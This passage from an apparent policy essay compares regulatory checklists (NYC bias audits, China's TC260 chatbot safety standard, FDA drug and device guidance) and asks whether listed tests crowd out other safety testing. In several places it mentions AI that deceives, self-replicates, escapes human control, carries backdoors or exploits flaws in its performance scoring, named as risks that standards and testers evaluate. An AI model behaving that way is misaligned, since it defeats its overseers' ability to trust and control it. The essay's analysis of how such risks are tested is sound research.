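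The employer in the example might benefit from the exception for small numbers. Even if men and women had the same chance of selection, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. A bigger employer that selected 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.84, although luck would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time.

The rule also doesn't measure whether a selection method finds good employees. An employer that picked 100 of the same 200 applicants at random would pass about seven times in eight, even though the draw had nothing to do with who could do the job. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose method has an adverse impact must validate it, which means showing that it is related to the job. An employer that passes generally doesn't have to, so it could use a worthless personality test for years without any official asking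 whether it works.

### From a rule of thumb to a software metric

Computer scientists later turned the rule into a measure of algorithmic bias. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how they took this one part of discrimination law, named it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness toolkits, software that measures bias. A developer can run one of these toolkits, get a ratio of 0.85 and conclude that a model has no disparate impact.

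A court would need to know much more. Someone has to choose the right comparison population, and cases have failed because the claimant chose one that was too broad. For firefighters in Brooklyn, that population might be the residents of Brooklyn or of the whole city. A test of statistical significance follows, and judges give it more weight than the four-fifths rule. If the gap is significant, the employer can still argue that the practice serves a real business need. Watkins and colleagues conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. They deliberately did not examine how agencies use the rule in enforcement, where officials with little time may still find it useful.

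The toolkits' metric also calculates the ratio differently from the original rule. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the metric compares a minority with the majority. Suppose a hospital selects 38% of 300 women who apply and 50% of 100 men. Under the Guidelines the ratio is 0.76, as before, and the hospital fails. The metric divides the men's rate by the women's, because women are the majority, and the hospital passes with 1.32. The metric also sorts everyone into only two groups, so the software can hide a low selection rate for one ethnic minority by averaging it with a high rate for another.

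No regulator asked for this. The agencies published the caveats within a year of the rule, but an instruction to consider the circumstances is much harder to program than a ratio.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made a similar ratio compulsory. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit less than a year old before they use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

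The city's binding rules define the calculation, and an FAQ explains the rules. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the *impact ratio*. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor has to do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The 1978 Guidelines do not require comparisons of such combinations, so the city's list is broader in this respect.

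The audit has no pass mark, and according to the FAQ, the law does not require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may examine other features of a tool, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules require no further assessment. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

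Age and disability are not on the list. The 1978 Guidelines also left them out, because separate federal laws cover them. Disability would be hard to add because employers often don't know which applicants have one, and a single ratio would combine people with very different disabilities. A voice-analysis tool, for example, might reject people who stammer but would probably treat wheelchair users like anyone else. Age is much easier to measure, since employers can often estimate it from the year an applicant left school.

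### What employers did

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may have used no automated tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they do use. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other considerations. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider has no way to check. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when a missing audit could mean either a violation or an exemption.

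Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a worse result had a strong incentive to decide that the law did not apply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". DiNapoli's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's online compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's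 summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble with employers that had disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. Those are presumably the employers it most needed to find. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Did audits for age and disability decline?

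There is no good evidence that employers or software vendors cut back on testing for age or disability bias. The compliance studies all began after the law took effect, so none can show how many had previously done such testing. Few audits were published, so a large shift away from other testing is unlikely anyway. In the multitask model's terms, the reward for listed work was tiny, because an employer could decide it was exempt and would probably never hear from the city.

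Auditing firms are a better place to look, because some already had broader tests that they could drop. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their firm, Eticas, built for Local Law 144 by tailoring its broader auditing framework to the law's requirements. They call these requirements a minimum set of bias tests and say that the range of demographic groups is among the subjects that need attention.

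Guidance displaced fuller testing if a client bought this tool instead of a full audit, but it widened testing if the client would otherwise have bought nothing. Eticas doesn't report how many clients fall into each group, but the second is probably more common, since only 18 of 391 employers have posted any audit.

The federal rule may soon disappear. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations on 31 July. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. By late October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To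 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders disagree with the Justice Department, replying that the Supreme Court has applied the law's disparate-impact provisions for years without finding that they conflict with the Constitution.

Rescission would withdraw the guidance but leave the statute in place, and the two are rarely separated so cleanly. NT Lakis expects the personnel office's change to have little practical effect on private employers. New York's law has its own definition of the ratio, and the toolkits will keep calculating theirs unless someone rewrites them. So vendors may keep dividing one selection rate by another long after the agencies that invented the rule have abandoned it.

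### China's 31 risks

New York's list had weak enforcement behind it, but China's has stronger enforcement. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China generally have to file them with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. This requirement resembles the strongest source of pressure in Parrillo's account, a regulator's power to keep a product off the market.

The assessment follows TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped it draft the document. An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing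 trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The company writes banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and grades the model's answers.

| What the company checks | Question bank | Random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the listed risks | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 for each of three methods: human graders, keywords and a classifier | At least 90% acceptable with each method |
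| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 questions covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test matters because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the one before it. The company must also check its training data. People must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Automated methods must check at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% of that sample acceptable.

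Even a listed risk may get little attention. The bank should have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The 90% pass rate applies to the whole sample, not to each risk, so a model could give unacceptable answers to all 20 questions on each of ten risks (200 in total) and still score about 90% if it handled the other 1,800 well.

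The fourth chapter of TC260-003 does mention more extreme dangers. It tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a company could file a complete report without testing for any of these dangers. The list covers some of them indirectly. For example, a question about making a nerve agent could come under promoting terrorism or endangering health. Such a question would test whether the chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, but not how much the model could help a chemist who got around its refusals.

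A national standard replaced this arrangement on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the pass and refusal rates. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the list of risks, the question banks and the refusal rates are now in appendices marked "for reference". The standard broadens the testing by recommending that question banks cover every language the service supports and any images, audio or video it generates. It also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

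The new standard leaves out the earlier passage about weapons, malware and self-replication. TC260 had published a separate framework on AI risks in the meantime, so the drafters may have thought the subject belonged there. But a compliance officer who read only the new standard would no longer find even a reminder of these risks.

### What Chinese developers tested without a requirement

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for two unlisted risks, self-replication and cyber offence, but has not published the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both appear in the unassessed chapter of TC260-003, which may have influenced DeepSeek, or its researchers may have been curious. The same paper describes a voluntary framework from July 2025 that includes thresholds for cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. The framework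 came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped to draft TC260-003, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

Most of the other evidence suggests that developers did little, or at least published little. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) or Alibaba Cloud in either of its comparisons. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. It adds that the authorities remain focused on content control rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

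This is consistent with the view that guidance narrows testing, since the state asked for content tests and the laboratories ran content tests. It is also consistent with the laboratories never having intended to test for anything else. Comparing their testing before and after the list doesn't help much, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading developer, were both founded in 2023, less than a year before TC260-003, and have hardly any earlier record.

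Comparing Chinese developers with developers elsewhere is more useful. Mistral, a French company, had not published a safety framework by June 2026 either, and TC260-003, with its list of 31 risks, was not written for Mistral's home market. If a developer that doesn't have to satisfy that list also shows little public sign of testing for extreme risks, the list is probably not the main reason Chinese developers show so little.

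Practical reasons also make it doubtful that the required tests took many resources from other tests. The main assessment needs at least 3,600 graded answers, which take trivial computing power for a company that serves millions of users. Judging whether an answer harms the image of the state takes a different specialist from judging whether a laboratory protocol would work. The requirements for cleaning and labelling training data are more burdensome and could compete with other tests for money, if not for the same people. According to the Asia Society, several people at the Shanghai conference blamed American restrictions on computing power for leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their explanation does not involve the list.

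The closest thing to a recorded decline comes from a tester rather than a developer. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank, launched a safety benchmark that covered, among other things, whether a model seeks power or shows hostility to humanity. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only on hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Its published results for all of 2025 covered only hallucination and the security of coding models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

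CAICT evidently published on fewer subjects than it had planned, but TC260-003 probably wasn't the cause. CAICT launched the broad version two months after TC260-003 came out, so the list had not discouraged it. Nor did CAICT narrow what it published to politics and discrimination, the subjects the list emphasises. Hallucination is a relatively minor item on the list, though it is easy to measure and interests customers. CAICT may have run tests that it did not publish.

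Even the narrower programme was somewhat relevant to extreme risks. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT, in its coding tests, found most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In the same period, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That judgement may explain the missing power-seeking results better than any compliance burden.

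### After the government named the risks

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version warned that AI could help people make weapons and might escape human control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its main principles. Its preface discusses automated cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and an appendix covers managing the risks of agents. Chinese guidance has mentioned extreme risks since TC260-003, but it has not set a question bank or a pass rate for them.

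The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies, and thought that following it would also earn users' trust. American banks follow guidance for much the same reasons. But a general warning about loss of control, unlike a required refusal rate of 95%, gives a company no way to tell whether it has done enough testing.

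CAICT changed first. In February 2026, five months after the second version of the framework, it released a new benchmark covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China called this the most comprehensive overhaul of CAICT's evaluations yet, but noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new scope. Companies volunteer for these assessments, and CAICT has kept most of the results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. A developer that did badly on deception might therefore face little public pressure to improve.

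In late 2025 Concordia AI, an outside tester, began monitoring models from 15 developers around the world, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the project as the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The project shows that such tests were feasible without a government question bank, but not whether developers ran similar ones internally.

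The clearest example from a developer concerns cyber offence. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published this result even though it was not especially flattering, since the previous model had scored only 33%. Framework 3.0 can hardly have prompted this work, because it appeared less than six weeks before the release and Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier. Previous versions of the framework could have contributed, as could the worldwide alarm about AI hacking in 2026.

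Other developers were also paying more attention to safety that autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and work at DeepSeek on agents that exploit flaws in how their performance is scored. None of these is a test for biological weapons, though. They also came as models were rapidly becoming more capable, which would have given developers a reason to be careful under any guidance.

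China may not require tests for extreme risks for some time. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". According to AI Safety in China, the six priorities for new standards that TC260 published the following month include agent safety and chatbots that imitate people, but not biological weapons or loss of control. Until a standard covers those risks, any testing Chinese developers do for them is voluntary.

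## Does listed testing crowd out other work? The FDA's record

New York's bias audits and China's 31 risks are too recent to show how a list affects companies' testing over ten or twenty years. The FDA's guidance on drugs and medical devices has a longer record. Although this guidance is not binding, companies usually follow it because the agency can keep their products off the market. The record includes guidance on heart-rhythm studies for new drugs, heart trials for diabetes drugs, checks on factory software and, most recently, medical devices that use AI.

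### A heart-rhythm study for almost every new drug

Some drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart slow its electrical recovery after each beat. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG) as a longer QT interval and raises the risk of torsades de pointes, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm that can cause sudden death. By 2005, several drugs had left the market because of torsades. That year, regulators and drug companies agreed on a common guideline, E14, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The FDA's edition, *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), recommends a dedicated QT experiment for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream.

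In this experiment, the "thorough QT study", volunteers, usually healthy, take the new drug or a placebo. Researchers correct the QT interval for heart rate and calculate, at each time point, how much longer it is on average with the drug than with the placebo. The drug passes if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval around the largest of these differences is below 10 milliseconds.

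Suppose the largest average difference is 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 2. The upper end is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or 7.3, so the drug passes because it is below the 10-millisecond limit. A drug with an average difference of 7 milliseconds and the same standard error fails, because its upper end is 10.3. The test is this strict because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsades, and the limit gives reasonable assurance that the true average is no higher than about 5 milliseconds.

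Some volunteers also take a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the study cannot detect this known effect, its finding that the new drug has no effect is unreliable. An AI developer could similarly check that its test detects a dangerous ability in a model known to have it.

Companies clearly did more heart-rhythm testing because of the guideline. Applied Clinical Trials (2016), a trade magazine, estimates that they ran about 500 thorough QT studies in ten years. What those studies prevented is less clear. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), three FDA scientists, write in *FDA's insights* that no drug has left the American market because of torsades since the guideline took effect, but they cite a 2013 paper for this. They also say that companies have become better at avoiding molecules that block the hERG channel, a passage for potassium in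 heart cells. Blocking this channel is the most common cause of a longer QT interval. The guideline gave companies a reason to screen for such molecules, but some would probably have done so anyway after seeing their competitors withdraw drugs.

Critics mainly complain that the QT interval is a weak proxy, and the FDA itself calls it an "imperfect biomarker". *Single Doses up to 800 mg of E-52862 Do Not Prolong the QTc Interval*, a study of one experimental drug, describes QT testing as sensitive but not specific: it catches dangerous drugs but also flags some harmless ones. The guideline allows for this, since a drug that fails the test mainly needs more ECGs in later trials. But a company choosing between two molecules may well drop the one that fails, because the extra ECGs cost money and a warning on the label would hurt sales.

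Ji and colleagues report scientists' concern that attention to QT may have led companies to choose inferior drugs, abandon promising lines of research or overlook other serious toxic effects. Overlooking other toxic effects would be displacement in the strict sense. But they don't count such cases, and when a company abandons a drug, there are no later trials to show whether it would have been safe.

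The guideline did let companies openly replace some testing. After a negative thorough QT study, they could almost always return to routine ECGs in later trials. One careful experiment on volunteers could therefore replace intensive monitoring of thousands of patients, which is probably a good trade if the experiment is sensitive enough.

### What changed after the 2015 answer

The thorough QT study was expensive partly because companies ran it separately from other studies. Norman Stockbridge, then head of the FDA division for heart and kidney drugs, said in Applied Clinical Trials' *Critical Update to Cardiac Safety Assessments* (2016) that the guideline had led companies to do a separate study "instead of piggybacking onto an existing study", and to do it late in development. The standard analysis also wasted data, because it used only the time point at which the QT interval looked worst.

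In December 2015, the ICH revised an answer in the guideline's Q&A document to let companies use ECGs from early trials, including the first in humans, if they also measured the drug's concentration in the blood. The revised answer appears in the FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2017). A statistical model uses all the measurements at once to estimate how the QT interval changes as the concentration rises. The 10-millisecond limit stayed the same. The answer came ten years after the guideline, partly because the FDA had first asked for a trial comparing the new method with the old one.

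Ji and colleagues examined the 424 QT reports that the FDA reviewed between January 2016 and July 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while studies using the new option rose from 6% to 39%. Most of the remaining reports concerned cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to give to healthy volunteers.

However, the number of thorough QT studies stayed roughly the same, because the FDA received more reports overall. *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, a recent review, says the number of thorough studies fell by 34%, but the figure is actually the drop in their share, in percentage points. The new option seems to have been used mainly for additional QT testing, rather than to replace thorough studies.

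Companies were also slow to ask the FDA to accept early-trial data, the cheaper option, in place of a thorough study. They ran 134 thorough studies in 2016 or later, 96 of them without having asked. In 36 of the other 38 cases, the FDA refused, usually because the early trials had not reached high enough concentrations. In the last two, it agreed, but the company ran the thorough study anyway. These figures overstate how often the FDA refused, because a company whose request succeeded would normally skip the thorough study and so not be counted.

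Some of the 96 may have known that their data would not qualify. Others may have feared, like Parrillo's interviewees, that an unusual approach would cause trouble in review. A regulatory affairs department has little to gain by being the first to leave out the thorough QT study, which, according to Celerion's *Should you run a dedicated TQT study*, the industry had accepted as the "cornerstone" for almost two decades.

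The new method also made the thorough studies smaller. Ji and colleagues found that studies using it as their main analysis had a median of 67% fewer participants when separate groups took the drug and the placebo, and 35% fewer when each person took both in turn. For nirmatrelvir, one of the two ingredients of the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid, the company needed only ten healthy volunteers. The drug's level in their blood reached 1.5 times the highest that the FDA expected in patients, short of the usual twofold margin. Since 2022, however, another revision of the Q&A has let strong laboratory and animal results compensate for a smaller margin. The FDA accepted the evidence because nirmatrelvir had little effect on the hERG channel and did not lengthen the QT interval in an animal study.

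In the multitask model, the revised answer left more money for other work by making listed work cheaper. Ji and colleagues counted only QT reports, so their figures cannot show whether companies spent the savings on other safety studies. A QT study probably displaces less other safety work than an AI evaluation does. The specialists who read ECGs could not have studied liver damage instead, so the two kinds of drug study compete mainly for money. An AI company's engineers can often move from one evaluation to another within a week.

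### Diabetes drugs and the heart

Before 2008, the FDA's requirements left a gap in the testing of diabetes drugs. Cardiovascular disease is the main cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes, but companies could win approval by showing that a drug lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. According to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, their trials were typically short and tended to exclude people who already had heart disease or poor kidney function. Companies therefore learned little about whether lowering HbA1c also reduced cardiovascular disease.

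In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen showed that rosiglitazone, then the best-selling diabetes drug, led to more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events than a placebo or various competing drugs. *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*, an interview with Nissen, attributes new trial requirements to this discovery.

The FDA issued those requirements as guidance in December 2008. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* explains how they worked. A company had to compare cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the new drug with those in control groups. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means 30% more events with the drug. Before approval, the upper end of the risk ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another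 trial after approval to show that the risk ratio was below 1.3.

Because the limits applied to the upper end of the interval, even a harmless drug could fail if the trial was too small. A standard formula gives the number of events a trial needs when the two groups are the same size and the drug makes no difference:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

M is the limit, 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of success. The company needs about 122 events if M is 1.8 and about 610, five times as many, if M is 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, 610 events require about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 people followed for three years. A trial in patients with twice that risk needs half as many patient-years.

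Companies therefore had a practical reason to enrol the sicker patients they used to exclude, and the FDA recommended doing so. *GLP-1RAs in type 2 diabetes* reports that the trials needed at least two years of cardiovascular safety data, and names six large trials of drugs from a single class. Schnell, Rydén and colleagues (2016) point out in *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* that only a few studies before 2008 had examined how diabetes drugs affect cardiovascular risk. So total testing rose a great deal. *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* credits the guidance with starting numerous trials even though it was not legally binding.

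The FDA had asked companies only to rule out harm, but some of the trials found benefits. In the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, fewer patients died of cardiovascular causes on the drug empagliflozin than on a placebo. *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* lists this among the programme's unexpected benefits, along with a trial's finding that another drug, canagliflozin, helped patients' kidneys. Such results changed the advice that American and European diabetes associations gave doctors in 2018.

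SAVOR-TIMI 53, a trial of saxagliptin, found that the drug did not raise the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, but that more of the patients who took it were hospitalized for heart failure. The guidance required companies to count only the first three events, although they could add others. The trial found the heart failure problem because its investigators followed thousands of patients for about two years and recorded much of what happened to them.

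This is the best evidence in the FDA's record that testing for a listed risk can also uncover unlisted ones. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of test. A set of multiple-choice questions about biology records only the answers to those questions, so it could never produce an equivalent of the heart failure finding. A long simulated deployment, in which an AI agent works on realistic tasks and testers read what it did, might produce one. But drug companies can spend several years on a trial because the molecule stays the same, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before a study of that length ends.

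Judging by the number of patient-years, the trials were expensive. Companies might have paid for them by cutting other safety studies or by giving up on less promising diabetes drugs. Finding out whether they did would require comparing the companies' research budgets from before and after 2008 and accounting for other changes in the drug industry.

In 2018 a panel of FDA advisers voted to continue the trials but improve them. Two years later the FDA replaced the guidance with a draft that no longer called for trials of every new diabetes drug to rule out a fixed risk ratio. The draft kept the broader range of patients, and it recommended testing drugs for longer and in more people who were older or had heart or kidney disease.

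### Screenshots and factory software

Medical device manufacturers must validate the software they use in production, which means showing that it does the job they need it for. The requirement covers software such as a program that controls the temperature of a curing oven or a spreadsheet that tracks defects, but the FDA has separate recommendations for software inside the device itself. In its 2002 guidance, the agency already encouraged companies to put more effort into software whose failure could hurt somebody.

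Most companies did not work that way. Novak (2026), a consultant, writes that they often took a screenshot of every step of every test, however trivial, probably because they were unsure what documentation they needed and worried about compliance. The habit lasted two decades. *FDA Computer System & Software Validation*, an article by the software vendor Greenlight Guru, describes the typical effort as heavy on documentation, with little critical thinking about what needed assurance. The article reproduces slides by Cisco Vicenty, an FDA programme manager.

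People in the industry often describe this imbalance as 80% of effort spent on documents and 20% on testing. No known survey or measurement supports the figure, so it is best treated as a slogan. Vicenty's slides come closest to an official source, but they support only the general complaint. When the FDA explained why it wrote new guidance, it gave no ratio and said that manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and a more flexible approach.

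The FDA released a draft of its new guidance in September 2022 and finalized it three years later as *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025). In February 2026, a day after a new quality regulation took effect, it reissued the guidance as *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). Under the guidance, a manufacturer first decides whether a software failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If so, it should test more rigorously and collect more evidence. Otherwise, lighter testing and a shorter record are enough.

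The new guidance also explicitly accepts unscripted testing. One kind is exploratory testing, in which testers use what they have just learned to design the next test, and look for hidden properties and unanticipated behaviour. This is close to what AI developers call open-ended testing. The FDA says manufacturers may find unscripted testing more suitable even for some high-risk functions.

To make such testing auditable, the FDA describes what the record of an exploratory test should contain. The tester writes down general objectives with pass or fail criteria, what the test covered, any problems, a conclusion, and who did the work and when. The tester doesn't need a step-by-step script, and the company can use the software's logs instead of screenshots. In the FDA's example, which has a record about a page long, a tester explores a spreadsheet for tracking defects and accidentally types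 text where a number should go. The spreadsheet shows an error, the company adds a rule that blocks text, and the tester tries again successfully.

Even with this permission, manufacturers worried about how much they had to write down. At a webinar on the FDA's 2022 draft guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, Vicenty stressed that unscripted testing "does not mean undocumented". One participant asked whether the agency should call it "abridged" testing instead. Another pointed out that the regulation at the time required companies to validate software "according to an established protocol", and asked whether unscripted testing would violate that requirement. Vicenty replied that companies had a lot of flexibility in deciding what counted as a protocol.

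This case partly supports the sceptics, since companies produced a lot of paperwork that added little to safety. But the same people had to write the documents and run the tests, so the paperwork probably also reduced testing. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Advancing the Transition to Computer Software Assurance* describes the old approach as taking a lot of staff time during a global staffing shortage.

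The evidence is mostly testimony, some of it from people who sell help with validation, and it does not show how many tests companies gave up. It is also not yet clear whether the new guidance has increased testing. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that the FDA did not adopt suggestions to align the document more closely with similar guidances. A company that has to satisfy several guidances may keep the most thorough paperwork to be safe.

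Factory software is in some respects a better comparison for AI evaluations than a drug trial, since testers can easily repeat a test and a computer can record it automatically. But a manufacturer knows what its oven controller is for and most of the ways it might fail, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model knows neither. The developer would therefore lose more if paperwork crowded out exploratory testing.

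### What developers of AI medical devices tested

The FDA has cleared more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them tools for reading X-rays and other scans. Three studies of the agency's public records show how little developers have reported about clinical testing. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) summarise their 2021 study of 130 devices in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) also searched for registered trials and published results.

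| | Wu and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 130, from 2015 to 2020 | 903, up to August 2024 | 1,357, up to December 2025 |
| Prospective studies | 4 devices | 53 devices, 12 of them with randomised trials | 30 registered trials |
| Results for groups of patients | 17 devices | 145 devices by sex, 117 by age | 9 registered trials |
| Effects on patients' health | Not counted | Not counted | 3 devices |

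A prospective study collects data while doctors are using the device, so it can reveal that they misunderstand the results or rely on them too much. A retrospective study runs the software on old scans. None of the 54 high-risk devices in Wu and colleagues' sample had a prospective study, and 59 of the 130 public summaries did not give the number of patients. Of the 903 devices Windecker and colleagues reviewed, 218 were explicitly reported to have had no clinical performance study, and another 180 had no information on whether one was done.

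To show why this matters, Wu and colleagues also trained three versions of a program to detect collapsed lungs, each on chest X-rays from a different American hospital centre, and tested each version at all three. Accuracy, measured by AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing), fell substantially when a version was tested at another centre. Among patients at a Boston hospital, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the version trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. A developer that tested only at its own hospital would have missed both the drop in accuracy and the wider gaps.

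Developers probably did more testing than the newest study's figure of three devices suggests. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials partly by following links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that the summaries did not mention. Windecker and colleagues had earlier counted 53 devices with prospective studies in a smaller sample, while the later study found only 30 prospective trials. Still, a trial that hospitals cannot find is of little use to them in deciding whether to buy a device.

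Windecker and colleagues' data give some reason to think that missing studies matter. By August 2024, companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices that explicitly had no clinical study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites another analysis in which devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Hardware may explain part of the difference, though. Companies recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with equipment but only 2% of software-only devices, and a recall for a faulty part is unrelated to how well the AI was tested.

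The FDA asked for little in its guidance at the time of the first study. Wu and colleagues noted that there were no established best practices for evaluating AI devices, and one of them, James Zou, told MedCity News that the evaluation of AI was "very much a work-in-progress" for the regulator. By 2026, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the guidance recommended prospective trials but did not require them, even for high-risk devices. Reporting had improved only slightly. About 13% of devices in the first study had results for particular groups of patients, and 16% in the second had results by sex. However, the two studies counted somewhat different things, and the later sample probably included many of the same devices.

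There is little evidence of displacement among these devices, since developers did too little of the recommended testing for it to crowd out anything else. Their record is more consistent with the view that companies test very little unless someone insists. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It can usually do this without a new clinical trial, and the older device may never have had one. Prospective trials are slow and expensive, and investors often care more about clearance than about evidence that patients benefit.

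The 2008 diabetes guidance was no more binding than the guidance on AI devices, but drug companies enrolled thousands of patients because their approval depended on the result. Device makers could ignore a recommendation and still get clearance. Developers of general-purpose models are in some ways even freer, because they can release a model without waiting for approval.

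## Did data protection guidance produce tests or paperwork? The GDPR's record

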